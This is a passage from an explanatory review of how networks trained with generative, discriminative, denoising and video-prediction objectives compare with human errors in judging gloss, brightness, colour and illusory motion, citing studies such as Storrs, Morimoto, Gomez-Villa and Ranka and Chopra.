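| PixelVAE against ResNet | Training images, ten-number code, readout | Objective and architecture | PixelVAE closer to people |
| 28 variants, 14 of each kind | Training images, objective within each kind | Depth, learning rate, batch size and other settings | 11 of the 14 PixelVAEs beat every ResNet |
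| ResNet that outputs a gloss value | Basic architecture | Labels and training images | Better than the two-category ResNet, worse than the PixelVAE |
| Joint Energy Models | Architecture, training images, readout | Share of generative training | An equal mixture closest to people |

Testing the 28 variants answers the objection that Storrs and colleagues happened to choose good settings for one kind of network and poor settings for the other. The three PixelVAEs that fell short had failed to train because of their learning rates. But no variant was a PixelVAE trained on gloss labels or a ResNet trained to model images, so the objective and the architecture still varied together.

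A network trained on two categories only has to put each picture on the correct side of a boundary, and its objective puts little constraint on the order of the pictures on either side. Its distances from the boundary may therefore be a poor measure of how glossy one shiny surface is compared with another. Storrs and colleagues addressed this by training a ResNet to output a number, using surfaces whose reflectance varied continuously. It recovered the true gloss almost perfectly and matched people better than the first ResNet, but it did not make their systematic errors. The crude labels therefore cannot fully explain the first ResNet's mismatch with people. The result also shows that the images contained enough information to judge gloss correctly, so the images did not force people to err.

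Another of their models, a simpler autoencoder trained without labels to reconstruct the same kind of picture, predicted people's judgments less well than the true reflectance did. This suggests that unsupervised learning alone is not enough to reproduce those judgments. Whatever the PixelVAE gets right must come from something more specific, such as its very small code, its prediction of each pixel from its neighbours or its architecture.

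Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, held the architecture fixed. They used Joint Energy Models, the hybrids that Golan and colleagues had tested on small photographs, and trained them on the gloss pictures with the objective

*α* × (generative objective) + (1 − *α*) × (discriminative objective)

after rescaling the generative part so that both parts pushed the weights about equally hard. They trained networks at eleven values of *α*, from 0 (purely discriminative) to 1 (purely generative), and compared them with the same human ratings. The purely discriminative network matched people better than the purely generative one. The best match came at *α* = 0.5, and it beat both the PixelVAE and the ResNet, which Chang Ortega and colleagues had retrained after reproducing the original results almost exactly. They conclude that differences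 in architecture confounded the original advantage of the generative network.

That conclusion is right about generative training in general, but it does not rule out part of the original account. A Joint Energy Model's generative objective trains the network to give real pictures a higher likelihood than pictures it produces itself. It does not train the network to predict each pixel from its neighbours, so the networks at *α* = 1 did not test the PixelVAE's objective in a new architecture. The comparison also used only the 50 rated surfaces, for which the true reflectance already accounts for 73% of the variance, and left out the relief sequences, where people's errors are the whole pattern to be explained. With two training runs at each setting, the exact position of the peak is uncertain.

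PixelVAEs trained on different images made similar predictions. Storrs and colleagues trained five more on surfaces with continuously varying gloss and another on ten new shapes under 50 new lighting environments. All matched people better than the original ResNets did in every experiment.

### Learning from people or from physics

In the second study, Morimoto and colleagues, including Storrs and Fleming, trained networks directly on people's answers rather than looking for an objective that produces human errors as a by-product.

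The researchers rendered 36 objects in 36 lighting environments from three viewpoints, for a total of 3,888 images, and gave each object a random specular reflectance. Online participants used a slider to adjust the reflectance of a reference object until it looked as glossy as the test object. Checks for inattentive answers left 295 of the 467 participants. Each had judged 84 images twice, and each image had judgments from at least three people.

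Morimoto and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.86 between one person's settings and the average of the others who judged the same images. The average settings correlated with the true reflectance at only 0.52, and no individual exceeded 0.75. True reflectance therefore accounted for about 27% of the variance in the average settings, compared with 73% in the ratings that Storrs and colleagues collected. The surfaces in that earlier study were all versions of one bumpy sheet under six lighting environments. When Morimoto and colleagues restricted their analysis to a few shapes or lights, the correlation with the truth sometimes rose, so a narrow set of images can hide much of people's error.

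Networks of the same architectures were then trained on the same images to predict either the true reflectance or the human settings. This isolates the effect of the training targets much better than comparing a PixelVAE with a ResNet. Three layers were enough to predict people's answers about as well as individuals predict one another. Physical reflectance was much harder to learn. Three-layer networks stayed below a correlation of 0.70 with the truth even after training on 380,000 additional images. An 18-layer network, ResNet18, reached about 0.9 with extra images, but its correlation with people stayed under 0.5.

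That last number is almost exactly what one would expect from a network that shares none of people's specific mistakes. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, its correlation with people should be its correlation with the truth multiplied by theirs, 0.9 × 0.52, or 0.47. A perfect estimator of reflectance would correlate with people at 0.52. The more accurately a network estimates reflectance, the closer it gets to that figure and the less room it has to match people's errors. Morimoto and colleagues tested ResNet18 on only one split of the images into training and test sets, but the gap is far too large for that to matter much.

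Prokott, Tamura and Fleming (2021), in *Gloss perception*, found a similar trend in a simpler task, deciding whether an object was mirror-like or nearly matte. People got 87.6% of randomly chosen images right. To find informative errors, the researchers screened 31,500 images and selected 60 on which people's average answers were almost unrelated to the truth. They trained 2,700 networks with 1 to 12 layers on the true labels. More accurate networks were more like people if they were shallow but less like people if they were deep. Depth by itself had only a weak effect, and the most human-like tenth included networks of every depth.

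### One filter

Morimoto and colleagues also trained a single-filter network on the human settings. The filter covers 15 by 15 pixels and has a weight for each of three colours at every pixel, 675 weights in all. At each position in the image, the network multiplies the colour values under the filter by the weights and adds up the products. Its gloss estimate is the largest of these sums plus a constant.

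On images left out of training, the filter's estimates correlated with people's settings at 0.65 on average. Morimoto and colleagues calculate that this is 75% of the ceiling set by the agreement between people. The filter compares less well in terms of variance, explaining about 42% against 74% for a typical person. Still, it matched people better than any of the networks trained on the true reflectance, including ResNet18.

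The researchers trained the network 24 times on different parts of the data and got similar filters each time. Each had a bright blob, slightly taller than wide, on a darker background. Such a filter responds strongly to a small bright highlight that fits the blob, but only weakly to gradual shading, which brightens one side of the background and darkens the other so that the effects largely cancel. The blob was often yellowish and its surroundings bluish, like sunlight next to skylight. One or two fainter ridges ran past the blob at about 45° or 135° and responded to stretched highlights on curved surfaces. Single filters trained on the true reflectance did not develop such ridges.

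The network keeps only the largest response, so one strong highlight affects its output as much as twenty. This partly fits the effect of relief, since a bumpier surface is more likely to have at least one place that reflects a bright light towards the camera. But the network cannot capture the effect of highlight coverage, which may be one reason larger networks trained on human settings did better.

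To test whether the filter would reproduce known gloss illusions, the researchers rendered the diffuse and specular parts of each image separately, altered the specular part and recombined the two. People see a surface as less glossy when its highlights are rotated or shifted out of line with its shading, even though the highlights are otherwise unchanged. In both cases, the gloss estimates of the single-filter network and a three-layer network fell on average, more steeply for the three-layer network. Neither network was trained on such images. The estimates also fell when the researchers made the surface rougher or weakened the highlights, but that is easier to explain because both changes dim the highlights directly.

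This is good evidence that a misplaced highlight changes the image in a way that can be detected locally. A highlight normally sits where the diffuse shading is also bright, and moving it breaks up that pattern. But the test compared the networks with the known direction of the illusions and collected no new human judgments of the altered images. Rotating the highlights raised the estimated gloss in 790 of the 3,888 images, about a fifth. The PixelVAEs' predicted gloss, by contrast, did not measurably change when Storrs and colleagues shifted the highlights sideways. They suspect that their training set, single pictures of one kind of sheet, held too little information about three-dimensional shape.

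The filter also did well on images from other sources. On 42,120 renderings from another laboratory, its correlation with people's ratings was 0.63 to 0.64, depending on how the researchers grouped the images. It sorted 185 photographs of real materials into glossy and matte with 91.9% accuracy, compared with 71.9% for the three-layer network. Both accuracy figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the cutoff that worked best on those same photographs.

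### What is left of inverse optics

Both studies are evidence against the version of inverse optics in which people recover reflectance about as well as the image allows. The ResNet with continuous output recovered the gloss of the bumpy sheets almost perfectly, and ResNet18 came close on the 36 objects, while people made large and consistent errors on both. Morimoto and colleagues conclude that human gloss judgments probably don't involve sophisticated inverse-optics computations. In *A masterpiece of our brain* (2026), a statement from CMBB, the research centre behind their study, Morimoto adds that the brain appears to rely instead on efficient, reusable visual computations.

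The evidence does not rule out every version of the theory. ResNet18 learned which materials, shapes and lights to expect from the renderings alone, whereas people's expectations come from everyday life. An observer who inferred reflectance sensibly from everyday assumptions would also make systematic errors on these images, as the model of Weiss and colleagues does with faint moving patterns. To rule out this explanation, researchers would need to train a network to estimate reflectance from images that resemble what people normally see, and then show that its errors differ from people's.

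A simple computation may also be a form of inference. The two-weight network in the first section only subtracted, yet it was the best estimator of reflectance for its world. A filter that responds to highlights could likewise be a simple way to estimate specular reflectance that works well enough outside the laboratory.

The task also matters, because the instructions asked people to match the gloss level of two objects. Someone who sees no highlights on a polished object in flat light and calls it dull has reported its appearance correctly, even though its reflectance is high. Participants also saw still pictures on ordinary screens, and Morimoto and colleagues caution that judging an image differs from looking at a real object, which a person can move or walk around.

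### Why people err, or only how

Storrs and colleagues explain the errors as a by-product of learning. A visual system that learns to compress and predict images will learn that materials, shapes and lights change images in different ways, but it will separate them only partly. Where shape affects its representation of material, bumps will look shiny. The PixelVAEs were trained without human judgments, so their match with people's errors is a genuine prediction. The readout did use labels to find the boundary between glossy and matte, and a brain without labels would need another way to find it.

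A network trained on human gloss settings can't explain why people misjudge gloss, because it is trained to reproduce their errors. If people had judged bumpy surfaces to be duller, the same training would have produced a network that did so too. The network does provide a compact description of how people's judgments depend on the image, which is useful. Morimoto and colleagues warn against concluding that the visual system contains "gloss detector" filters like theirs, and present the filters as a way to identify the information that people use.

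If a blob and a ridge predict much of people's judgments, then a network whose code tracks the strength of highlights will match people fairly well, whatever its training objective. Storrs and colleagues could read the coverage, contrast and sharpness of highlights from a PixelVAE's code, and weakening any of the three lowered the network's predicted gloss. This may be why the object-recognition network did nearly as well on the 40 pairs. A good match to people is therefore weaker evidence for any one objective, and finer details, such as the peak at intermediate relief, matter more.

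The diagonal ridges still need explaining. Morimoto and colleagues rotated the colours of the lighting while keeping the old human settings, assuming that people's judgments would not change. The filter's colours rotated by about the same amount, so its colour preference comes from the lighting in the training images. The ridges changed much less. Turning all the objects by 90° shifted the ridges' angle by only 20°, and moving the light source from above to below hardly changed them. Morimoto and colleagues suggest that horizontal and vertical edges are so common in the world that a diagonal streak is better evidence of a highlight. To support that explanation, a network would have to develop the ridges without being trained on human answers. An unsupervised network might do so, since simple unsupervised learning from natural images already predicts the kinds of pattern that cells in the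 first visual area of the cortex respond to. But Morimoto and colleagues did not train one on their images, so the unsupervised account has not been tested against their much larger set of human errors.

Prokott and colleagues' human-like networks lie between the two approaches. Each learned only the true labels, but the program that chose their settings looked for agreement with people on the same 60 images later used as the test. The best network's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.70, while a typical person's correlated with those of the others at only 0.47. A correlation based on 60 images has a standard error of about 0.1, and this network was the best of thousands, so some of its lead is probably luck. Because human answers guided the search, the result can show that training on the truth is compatible with human errors, but not that it causes them.

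## Brightness and colour illusions in networks trained to remove noise

Removing noise from images is one of the simplest training objectives, and it needs no labels. Since 2019, researchers have looked for illusions like the two grey squares in networks trained this way, from small ones that clean up photographs to diffusion models that generate pictures. Many of these networks show illusions, but not always in the same direction as people.

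### Why a denoiser uses the surround

To train a denoiser, an engineer takes a clean image *x*, adds random noise to every pixel to make a noisy image *x̃*, and adjusts the network *D* to minimise the average of

‖*D*(*x̃*) − *x*‖²

which adds up the squared errors over all the pixels. *Solving Imaging Inverse Problems Using Plug-and-Play Denoisers* (2025) gives the solution: the best possible output is the average of all the clean images that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by their probability. As *Denoising* (2024) points out, this averaging blurs detail when the noise is heavy.

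A small example shows what the surround contributes. Let a patch and its surround have clean luminances *x* and *s*, measured from the average, each with a variance of 1. Neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to be alike, so let their correlation be 0.8. Noise with a variance of 1 is added to each separately, which gives the readings *p* and *q*. Using *p* unchanged as the estimate of *x* gives an average squared error of 1. Halving it cuts the error to 0.5, the lowest that *p* alone allows if all the quantities follow bell curves. The best estimate from both readings is

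0.40*p* + 0.24*q*

and its error is 0.40. The surround helps because its noise is unrelated to the patch's, so *q* is a second, weaker reading of nearly the same luminance.

For the two grey squares, *p* is 0, while *q* is −1 for the dark surround and +1 for the light one. This denoiser outputs −0.24 and +0.24, so the square on the dark surround comes out darker, whereas people see it as lighter. The two-weight network in the opening section subtracted the surround because it had to estimate reflectance. A denoiser doesn't have to separate reflectance from lighting, so it adds the surround instead.

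Deblurring reverses the sign of the surround's effect again. If blur mixes a fifth of the surround into the patch and a fifth of the patch into the surround, then 4⁄3*p* − 1⁄3*q* recovers the patch exactly, where *p* and *q* are the blurred values of the patch and surround. The square on the dark surround therefore comes out lighter, as it does for people.

Denoising counts as a generative objective because a good denoiser must learn which images are probable. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) presents this link as Tweedie's formula, in which the best estimate of the clean value is the noisy value plus the noise variance times the slope of the log-probability of noisy values. For the patch alone, the noisy values have a variance of 2, so that slope is −*p*/2 and the formula gives *p* − *p*/2, the same halving as before.

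### Towards the surround or away from it

People experience both assimilation, a shift in perceived colour or brightness towards that of the surround, and contrast, a shift away from it. *Chromatic Induction in Migraine* reports that striped surrounds tend to cause assimilation and uniform ones contrast, and that finer patterns cause more assimilation than coarse ones. In White's illusion, for example, identical grey bars interrupt the stripes of a black-and-white grating. The bars on the black stripes look lighter, even though most of their border touches white.

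*Influence of Stimulus Size on Simultaneous Chromatic Induction* describes assimilation as a kind of spatial averaging that makes colour signals more reliable, and contrast as an aid to colour constancy, which is seeing a surface as the same colour under different lights. On that account, denoising should produce assimilation and estimating surface colour should produce contrast, so neither objective alone would explain both effects. *A model of lightness perception guided by probabilistic assumptions* gives an example of this problem. Its model discounts the lighting and correctly predicts that the snake illusion is stronger than simple contrast, but fails on White's illusion. *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?* notes that few explanations predict both assimilation and contrast without adjustable settings.

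The choice of readout can also reverse the direction of the illusion. *Properties of artificial neurons that report lightness based on accumulated experience* describes a theory in which perceived lightness depends on how a patch ranks among patches that appear in similar surroundings in natural images. In the denoising example, clean patches with a surround of −1 average −0.8, with a standard deviation of 0.6. A patch of 0 is therefore lighter than 91% of them, but with a surround of +1 it is lighter than only 9% of the corresponding patches. The correlation between patch and surround that caused assimilation in the denoiser therefore causes contrast when lightness is read out as a rank.

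### Three objectives, five illusions

Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can Be Deceived by Visual Illusions*, trained networks with a single hidden layer to remove noise, remove blur or correct for the colour of the lighting. They treated the output image as the network's perception, so a network had the illusion if it darkened a grey target that people also see as darker.

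They tested five patterns. The Dungeon illusion has square targets within a grid, the Hong-Shevell illusion has rings, and the luminance gradient has identical discs on a background that goes from dark to light. The Chevreul illusion is a staircase of uniform grey bands that look uneven near their borders. The table gives the results for the greyscale versions.

| Illusion | What people see | Denoising | Colour constancy | Deblurring |
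|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dungeon | Shift towards the surround | Human-like | Reversed | Reversed |
| Hong-Shevell | Shift towards the surround | Human-like | Human-like | Human-like |
| White | Lighter bars on black stripes | Human-like, weaker | Human-like | Human-like |
| Luminance gradient | Shift away from the surround | Human-like, weaker | Human-like | Human-like |
| Chevreul | Uneven bands | Absent | Absent | Human-like |

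The Dungeon results fit the simple account, since the denoiser showed assimilation and the other two networks showed contrast. But the denoiser also showed contrast on the luminance gradient, which the two-reading example can't produce. A learned filter weighs many pixels at different distances, and some of the weights can be negative. A classical denoising algorithm, tested for comparison, reproduced the Hong-Shevell illusion but not the gradient, and a classical contrast enhancer did the reverse. In colour, the denoising network also failed on the gradient.

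Gomez-Villa and colleagues then kept the denoising objective and changed the architecture of a network with four hidden layers. Pooling, which merges neighbouring pixels, reversed the greyscale Dungeon illusion. Dilated filters, which sample pixels further apart, also reversed it in most cases, and they removed the gradient illusion. Residual connections, which carry a signal past some of the layers, removed both illusions in greyscale, except in one configuration that kept the Dungeon effect at the finest scale. In the simple denoiser, the greyscale Dungeon illusion disappeared once the targets were 8 pixels wide or more. It also weakened for very fine patterns, where people's illusions usually grow stronger. The same objective can therefore produce a human illusion, no illusion or a reversed one, depending on the architecture and the scale of the image.

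### Better denoisers with weaker illusions

In a longer study, *Visual Illusions Also Deceive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019), Gomez-Villa, Martín and colleagues trained networks with two and four hidden layers to remove noise, blur or both. They also tested a 17-layer denoiser that others had built for practical use. The small networks' responses shifted in the same direction as human perception in about 80% of cases, but the 17-layer network showed almost no illusions.

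In the colour version of the Dungeon pattern, the two targets have the same green value, 1. The two-layer denoiser gave them values of 0.38 and 0.76, while the 17-layer denoiser gave 0.98 for both. The deeper network also removed noise better, leaving an error of 2% on noisy photographs, compared with 11% for the two-layer network.

This is probably because the test images contained no noise. Gomez-Villa and colleagues found that a fixed weighted sum of the input pixels accounts for about 95% of the small networks' responses, but only 40% of the 17-layer network's. A network that always applies nearly the same weights processes a clean picture as if it were noisy. In the two-reading example, the best weight on the surround falls from 0.24 to 0.02 when the noise variance falls from 1 to 0.01. A more flexible network can adjust its weights when there is little noise to remove, which shrinks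 its illusions. On this account, the small networks' illusions come from both the objective and an architecture too simple to adapt.

Treating a network's output as a perceived colour also assumes that the output corresponds to what a person sees. To avoid this assumption, the researchers simulated a matching experiment that Ware and Cowan had run with people. An observer sees a coloured patch on a red, green or blue surround, then adjusts another patch on a neutral background until the two look the same. For a network, the match is the patch that produces the same response. People's matches moved away from the colour of the surround, but those of all six small networks moved towards it. The four-layer networks' shifts were about as large as people's but in the opposite direction. The 17-layer network's shifts were tiny and only sometimes human-like.

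Gomez-Villa and colleagues trace the reversal to the filters the networks learned. In the colour channels, these filters pass broad changes and suppress fine ones, so the patch takes on some of the colour of a large surround (assimilation), whereas people see the patch's colour shift away from that of the surround (contrast).

Li, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2021), in *Contrast Sensitivity Functions in Autoencoders*, found that depth had a similar effect on sensitivity to faint stripes of different widths. They trained networks with up to eight layers to undo the blur of the eye's optics and the noise of its light receptors. The best of the deeper networks had 21% less error than a shallow one, but networks with two or four layers matched people's sensitivity better than those with six or eight. The objective also mattered, because networks trained only to compensate for coloured lighting,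 or to reconstruct images after squeezing them through a narrow layer, did not develop human-like sensitivity.

### Diffusion models

A diffusion model is a denoiser trained at many noise levels. The noisy version of an image *x*₀ at step *t* is

*x*ₜ = √*ā*ₜ *x*₀ + √(1 − *ā*ₜ) *ε*

where *ε* is random noise and *ā*ₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as *t* rises. Usually the network learns to predict *ε*, which is equivalent to estimating the clean image. To generate a picture, it starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time. Engineers can also run the process backwards, using the network's own predictions in place of random noise, so that a given picture always turns into the same noise. This is called inversion.

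In *The Art of Deception*, Gomez-Villa, Wang and colleagues (2024) inverted illusions with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and looked at the pictures after a few steps. Two identical grey squares gradually became different shades, in the direction people see. The researchers suggest that a diffusion model trained on photographs pushes an unnatural picture towards what photographs usually look like, and that human vision may do something similar.

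The study's largest test used 22,366 greyscale illusions with the affected regions marked. At the strictest setting, a prediction counted as correct if the marked region became at least 20% darker. After ten steps of inversion, 84% of images passed, compared with 37% for a filter model of the kind Blakeslee and McCourt developed. But the test scored only darkening and didn't compare the region with an identical one elsewhere in the picture, so darkening the whole picture by 20% would also pass. At the loosest setting, where any darkening counted, Stable Diffusion's autoencoder passed 73% of the time without any inversion. The score for inversion at the strictest setting also rose from 44% after five steps to 84% after ten, as the pictures lost more of their structure. These percentages are therefore weak evidence that the model's judgments depend on context as people's do.

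The researchers then used a diffusion model to create illusions. They adjusted images during generation so that the model would represent identical targets with different intensities, and showed 40 of these images and 40 controls to 15 people. People said the targets differed in 64% of the designed images and 13% of the controls. This is better evidence because the model predicted which images would fool people before anyone had seen them. The experiment didn't test the direction of the illusions, since people answered only "identical" or "different". None of these tests compared the diffusion models with networks of the same architecture trained on another objective.

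### Looking for the illusion inside the network

*Denoising Models Develop Human-Like Perceptual Illusion Representations Across Architectures* (Ranka and Chopra, 2026) compares networks trained to remove noise with networks trained to classify images. It describes nine models, six denoisers and three classifiers, but reports results for four classifiers. Five of the denoisers are U-Nets, which shrink an image through a series of layers to a narrow bottleneck and then enlarge it again, with skip connections carrying detail directly from the shrinking layers to the enlarging ones. The sixth, DiT-XL/2, is a diffusion transformer, which divides the image into patches and uses attention to let each patch draw information from all the others. Two of the classifiers, ViT-B/16 and ViT-L/16, also use attention between patches.

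Ranka and Chopra tested networks on 35 colour illusions, each with two regions of the same physical colour that look different to people. They passed each image through a network once, usually with a little noise added, and measured the difference between the average responses to the two regions at each layer. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, is the average of the 35 differences divided by their standard deviation, so an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 7 give a *d* of 0.71. If the differences are normally distributed, this means the same region gets the stronger response in about 76% of images. A *d* of 0.29 corresponds to 61%, and a *d* of 0 to 50%.

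The table gives the largest effect size, ignoring its sign, in any layer of each network.

| Network | Training objective | Architecture | Peak effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent diffusion model, faces | Remove noise | U-Net | 0.98 |
| Diffusion model, faces | Remove noise | U-Net | 0.72 |
| DiT-XL/2 | Remove noise | Transformer | 0.71 |
| Diffusion model, churches | Remove noise | U-Net | 0.66 |
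| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Remove noise | U-Net | 0.66 |
| Diffusion model, bedrooms | Remove noise | U-Net | 0.57 |
| ResNet-50 | Classify | Convolutional | 0.49 |
| ViT-B/16 | Classify | Transformer | 0.29 |
| VGG-19 | Classify | Convolutional | 0.27 |
| ViT-L/16 | Classify | Transformer | 0.21 |
| DiT-XL/2, five untrained copies | None | Transformer | 0.10, 0.13, 0.36, 0.42, 0.74 |

Ranka and Chopra conclude that the objective matters more than the architecture, because every denoiser scored above 0.5 and every classifier scored below 0.5. They regard the transformers as the cleanest comparison because DiT-XL/2 and the two ViTs share a mechanism but differ in objective.

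### Does the objective matter more?

The untrained transformers are the most serious reason to doubt that training explains DiT-XL/2's score. One of the five copies with random weights scored 0.74, more than the trained network's 0.71. If the trained network were just another random copy, it would come first or second out of six a third of the time. The median untrained copy scored 0.36, which was also higher than both trained ViTs. Something other than training may therefore raise DiT-XL/2's score, such as its size, the way its responses were measured or the compressed code that it receives in place of pixels. Testing untrained ViTs would help to settle this, but Ranka and Chopra report no such results.

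Training clearly changed one result. In the model trained on churches, an attention-based measure gave an effect size of +0.95, compared with −0.17, −0.31 and −0.68 in three untrained copies. This comparison can't show whether the denoising objective or the training images caused the difference.

The sample is also small, at 35 images. Each effect size has a standard error of about 0.17 to 0.19, so the gap between 0.57 for the weakest denoiser and 0.49 for ResNet-50 is well within sampling error. Picking the largest effect size from many layers also inflates the result. When Ranka and Chopra randomly swapped the labels of the two regions in the church model, the largest of 246 effect sizes exceeded 0.69 in 5% of trials. That model's result of 0.66 avoids this problem because they chose its main layer in advance, but they found the other models' peaks by searching. The 0.66 also depended on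 taking the strongest channel (one of a layer's many feature maps) at each position. Three other ways of combining the channels gave between 0.36 and 0.39.

The classifiers received clean images, while the denoisers received slightly noisy ones. When both received clean images, the church model scored 0.47 and ResNet-50 scored 0.44. With light noise, they scored 0.46 and 0.37. Both gaps are much smaller than the one between the transformers.

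The effect size may not measure the illusion itself, either. It shows that a network responds differently to the two regions, but not that the difference goes in the direction people see. The regions are rectangles that include some of the background, so their pixels aren't identical even though the targets are. The rectangles' positions alone can also produce an effect as large as the one Ranka and Chopra are looking for. At the church model's main layer, pictures of random pixels gave an effect size of −0.72 for the same pairs of rectangles, compared with +0.38 for the illusions on the same measure. Ranka and Chopra treat the difference between these numbers as the effect of the illusion.

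The researchers compared the church model with FLODOG, an established model of human brightness perception, on greyscale patterns. In the best layer, the network's activity had a rank correlation of 0.78 with FLODOG's predicted brightness. On the 35 colour illusions, the average correlation was −0.02, which they attribute to FLODOG modelling only luminance. In another test, the response to the Ebbinghaus size illusion increased almost monotonically with the illusion's strength, but untrained networks also reached rank correlations of about 0.95, with inconsistent direction.

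A fairer test would train one architecture on the same images several times with each objective, then score whether each shift goes in the same direction as in human judgments. Chang Ortega and colleagues' gloss experiment, which mixed two objectives in one architecture, came closer to this than the nine-model comparison did.

### A signal that does not reach the picture

Ranka and Chopra also tested whether the network uses the channels that respond to illusions. In one bottleneck layer of the church model, they set 140 of the 512 channels to zero, those with an effect size of at least 0.5 in either direction. The difference between the two regions in the next layer fell by 44%, compared with an average of 5% when they removed 140 random channels. Because they had chosen the channels using the same 35 images they tested, they repeated the test, each time choosing channels from 34 images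 and measuring the effect on the one left out. The median reduction was then 22%, and the difference fell for 32 of the 35 images. The channels therefore do contribute to the difference in the next layer, but by less than the first test indicated.

They then tested whether this internal difference affects the output pixels. Each illusion had a control picture showing the same objects on a plain white background. They copied internal activity from the illusion into the network while it was rebuilding the control, and calculated what fraction of the illusion's extra brightness difference carried over. If the two regions differ by 10 units in the illusion picture and by 2 in the control, and the copied activity raises the control's difference to 6, the fraction is (6 − 2)/(10 − 2), or 0.5. In four networks the fraction was practically 0. Ranka and Chopra call such a signal a perceptual phantom,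 because it is active inside the network but absent from the output.

That experiment can't show much by itself. As a check, the researchers injected a large brightness signal that should have been visible, and it didn't change the pixels either, so the method seems unable to carry any injected signal through to the picture. Other tests don't depend on this method. Removing the illusion-sensitive channels while the network rebuilt the illusion barely changed the brightness difference, and amplifying them up to threefold had no consistent effect. In the layer with the strongest signal, removing them disturbed the picture 9–14% less than removing random channels did, but in the layer before it, removing them disturbed the picture 18–21% more.

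A denoiser can be expected to preserve a patch's true brightness, because training reduces errors such as brightness shifts. At the light noise levels used here, a good denoiser relies very little on the surround. With a noise variance of 0.03, the surround gets a weight of only 0.06 in the two-reading example. The outputs of the 2019 networks shifted because these were simple networks trained on heavier noise and then given clean pictures.

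The finding seems to conflict with the drifting grey squares in the inversion experiment. Ranka and Chopra suspect, but did not test, that inversion destroys the fine detail of the context faster than it destroys the target, which would shift the brightness without any process like human perception. The two studies also measured different things, since one followed the picture through repeated steps of inversion and the other examined responses during a single pass.

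### Using the training loss as the readout

Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested 25 image and video generators using their training loss, or prediction error, as the measure. A model that has learned what natural images look like should have a higher loss for pictures that look wrong. Fukiage gave the models pairs of pictures, an original and an altered version, and subtracted the original's loss from the altered version's. A positive result means that the change made the picture harder for the model to predict.

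Fukiage mirrored parts of the picture in 288 pairs of computer-rendered scenes so that shadows, reflections or the direction of light no longer fitted the objects. Another 280 pairs used faces with the eyes and mouth turned upside down. Participants (143 for faces and 105 for scenes) rated how natural each picture looked. The Bayesian theory of illusions treats perception as inference from expectations about the world, and this experiment tests whether a generator's expectations resemble people's.

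The models' losses partly matched human judgments. The best model's differences in loss correlated with human ratings at 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes, though the median model reached only 0.75 and 0.33. People easily noticed a misplaced shadow when the object was a teapot, whose spout and handle show which way it points, but tolerated the same change for shapes without such landmarks, and the losses followed this pattern. However, people strongly disliked small mismatches in the hue of reflections that barely raised the models' losses.

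The subtraction is essential because the loss for a single picture had almost no relation to its rated naturalness. That loss depends mostly on how complex the picture is. Removing an object's shadow, for instance, can lower the loss while making the scene physically wrong. In all 25 models, the losses for scenes agreed best with human ratings at a higher noise level than the one at which the models responded most strongly to the changes. Agreement with people therefore depends on more than detecting that a picture has been altered.

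Fukiage compared the generators with 12 encoders, networks that turn images into internal codes. The five best generators had a median correlation of 0.82 with human ratings of faces, compared with 0.66 for the five best encoders, even though Fukiage chose each encoder's best layer after seeing the human data. For scenes the figures were 0.60 and 0.49. But the comparison used the difference in loss between two pictures for generators and the distance between their codes for encoders. A difference in loss has a sign, whereas the distance shows only how much changed, not whether the change made the picture look worse. The generators also differed from one another in size, architecture and training images, and Fukiage acknowledges that the comparison can't isolate the effect of the training objective.

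## Illusory motion and the motion aftereffect

Another training objective that needs no labels is predicting the next frame of a video. Researchers have used networks trained this way to study why people see motion in some still pictures. A related illusion, the motion aftereffect, depends on what a person was looking at a few seconds earlier, so it also tests whether a network's past input affects its present responses.

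### The Rotating Snakes

The best-known still picture that seems to move is Rotating Snakes, by the psychologist Akiyoshi Kitaoka. It consists of rings of small elements that repeat in the order black, blue, white, yellow. Most people see the rings turn from black towards blue. A greyscale version, with dark grey in place of blue and light grey in place of yellow, also seems to move. The motion is strongest in the corner of the eye and just after an eye movement or a blink, and it disappears if the elements are in a symmetrical order.

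Many of the explanations that Kirubeswaran and Storrs (2023) review in *Inconsistent illusory motion in predictive coding deep neural networks* assume that the visual system processes some elements faster than others. If one element registers before its neighbour, the pair produces a weak signal of motion from the first to the second, as two lamps do when they flash in turn. The table shows what this predicts for each pair of neighbours in the greyscale version, on a mid-grey background.

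| Pair, in the direction people see | Brighter element registers first | Higher-contrast element registers first | Higher contrast first, plus reverse phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black to dark grey | Opposite | Same | Same |
| Dark grey to white | Opposite | Opposite | Same |
| White to light grey | Same | Same | Same |
| Light grey to black | Same | Opposite | Same |

In the reverse phi illusion, a shape seems to move backwards if it switches between darker and lighter than its background as it jumps. This reverses the prediction for the two pairs that have one element darker and one lighter than the background grey. In 2005 Conway and colleagues found that people see all four pairs move in the same direction, and proposed the combination in the last column. Bach and Atala-Gérard showed in 2020 that standard models of motion-detecting cells also respond to the pattern as if it rotated, provided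 the cells' output levels off for strong signals.

### Predictive coding and PredNet

Those theories describe how the illusion might arise, and predictive coding offers a reason why it does. The brain, on this account, constantly predicts its sensory input, and higher visual areas send their predictions down to lower ones. Each lower area compares the prediction with its actual input and sends only the difference, the prediction error, back up to correct the next prediction. In 1999 Rao and Ballard used the theory to explain why some cells in the primary visual cortex respond strongly to a short bar but weakly to a long one. The ends of a long bar make its middle predictable, which leaves little error to send up.

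Lotter, Kreiman and Cox (2016) built PredNet on this idea in *Deep Predictive Coding Networks for Video Prediction and Unsupervised Learning*. The network is a stack of layers that processes each video frame in two passes.

The first pass runs from the top layer to the bottom and updates each layer's representation units, which keep a memory from frame to frame. The update uses the units' previous state, the layer's last prediction error and the state of the layer above. The second pass runs upwards. Each layer uses its representation units to predict its input, then subtracts the prediction from the actual input to get its error. The bottom layer's input is the frame itself, so it predicts a picture. Every other layer's input is a filtered and condensed version of the error from the layer below.

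Separate units hold positive and negative errors. If the network predicts a brightness of 0.4 for a pixel and the true value is 0.7, the positive unit is 0.3 and the negative unit is 0. If the true value is 0.2, the positive unit is 0 and the negative unit is 0.2. Training minimises a weighted sum of the error units' activity across layers and frames, leaving out the first frame because the network has nothing to predict it from.

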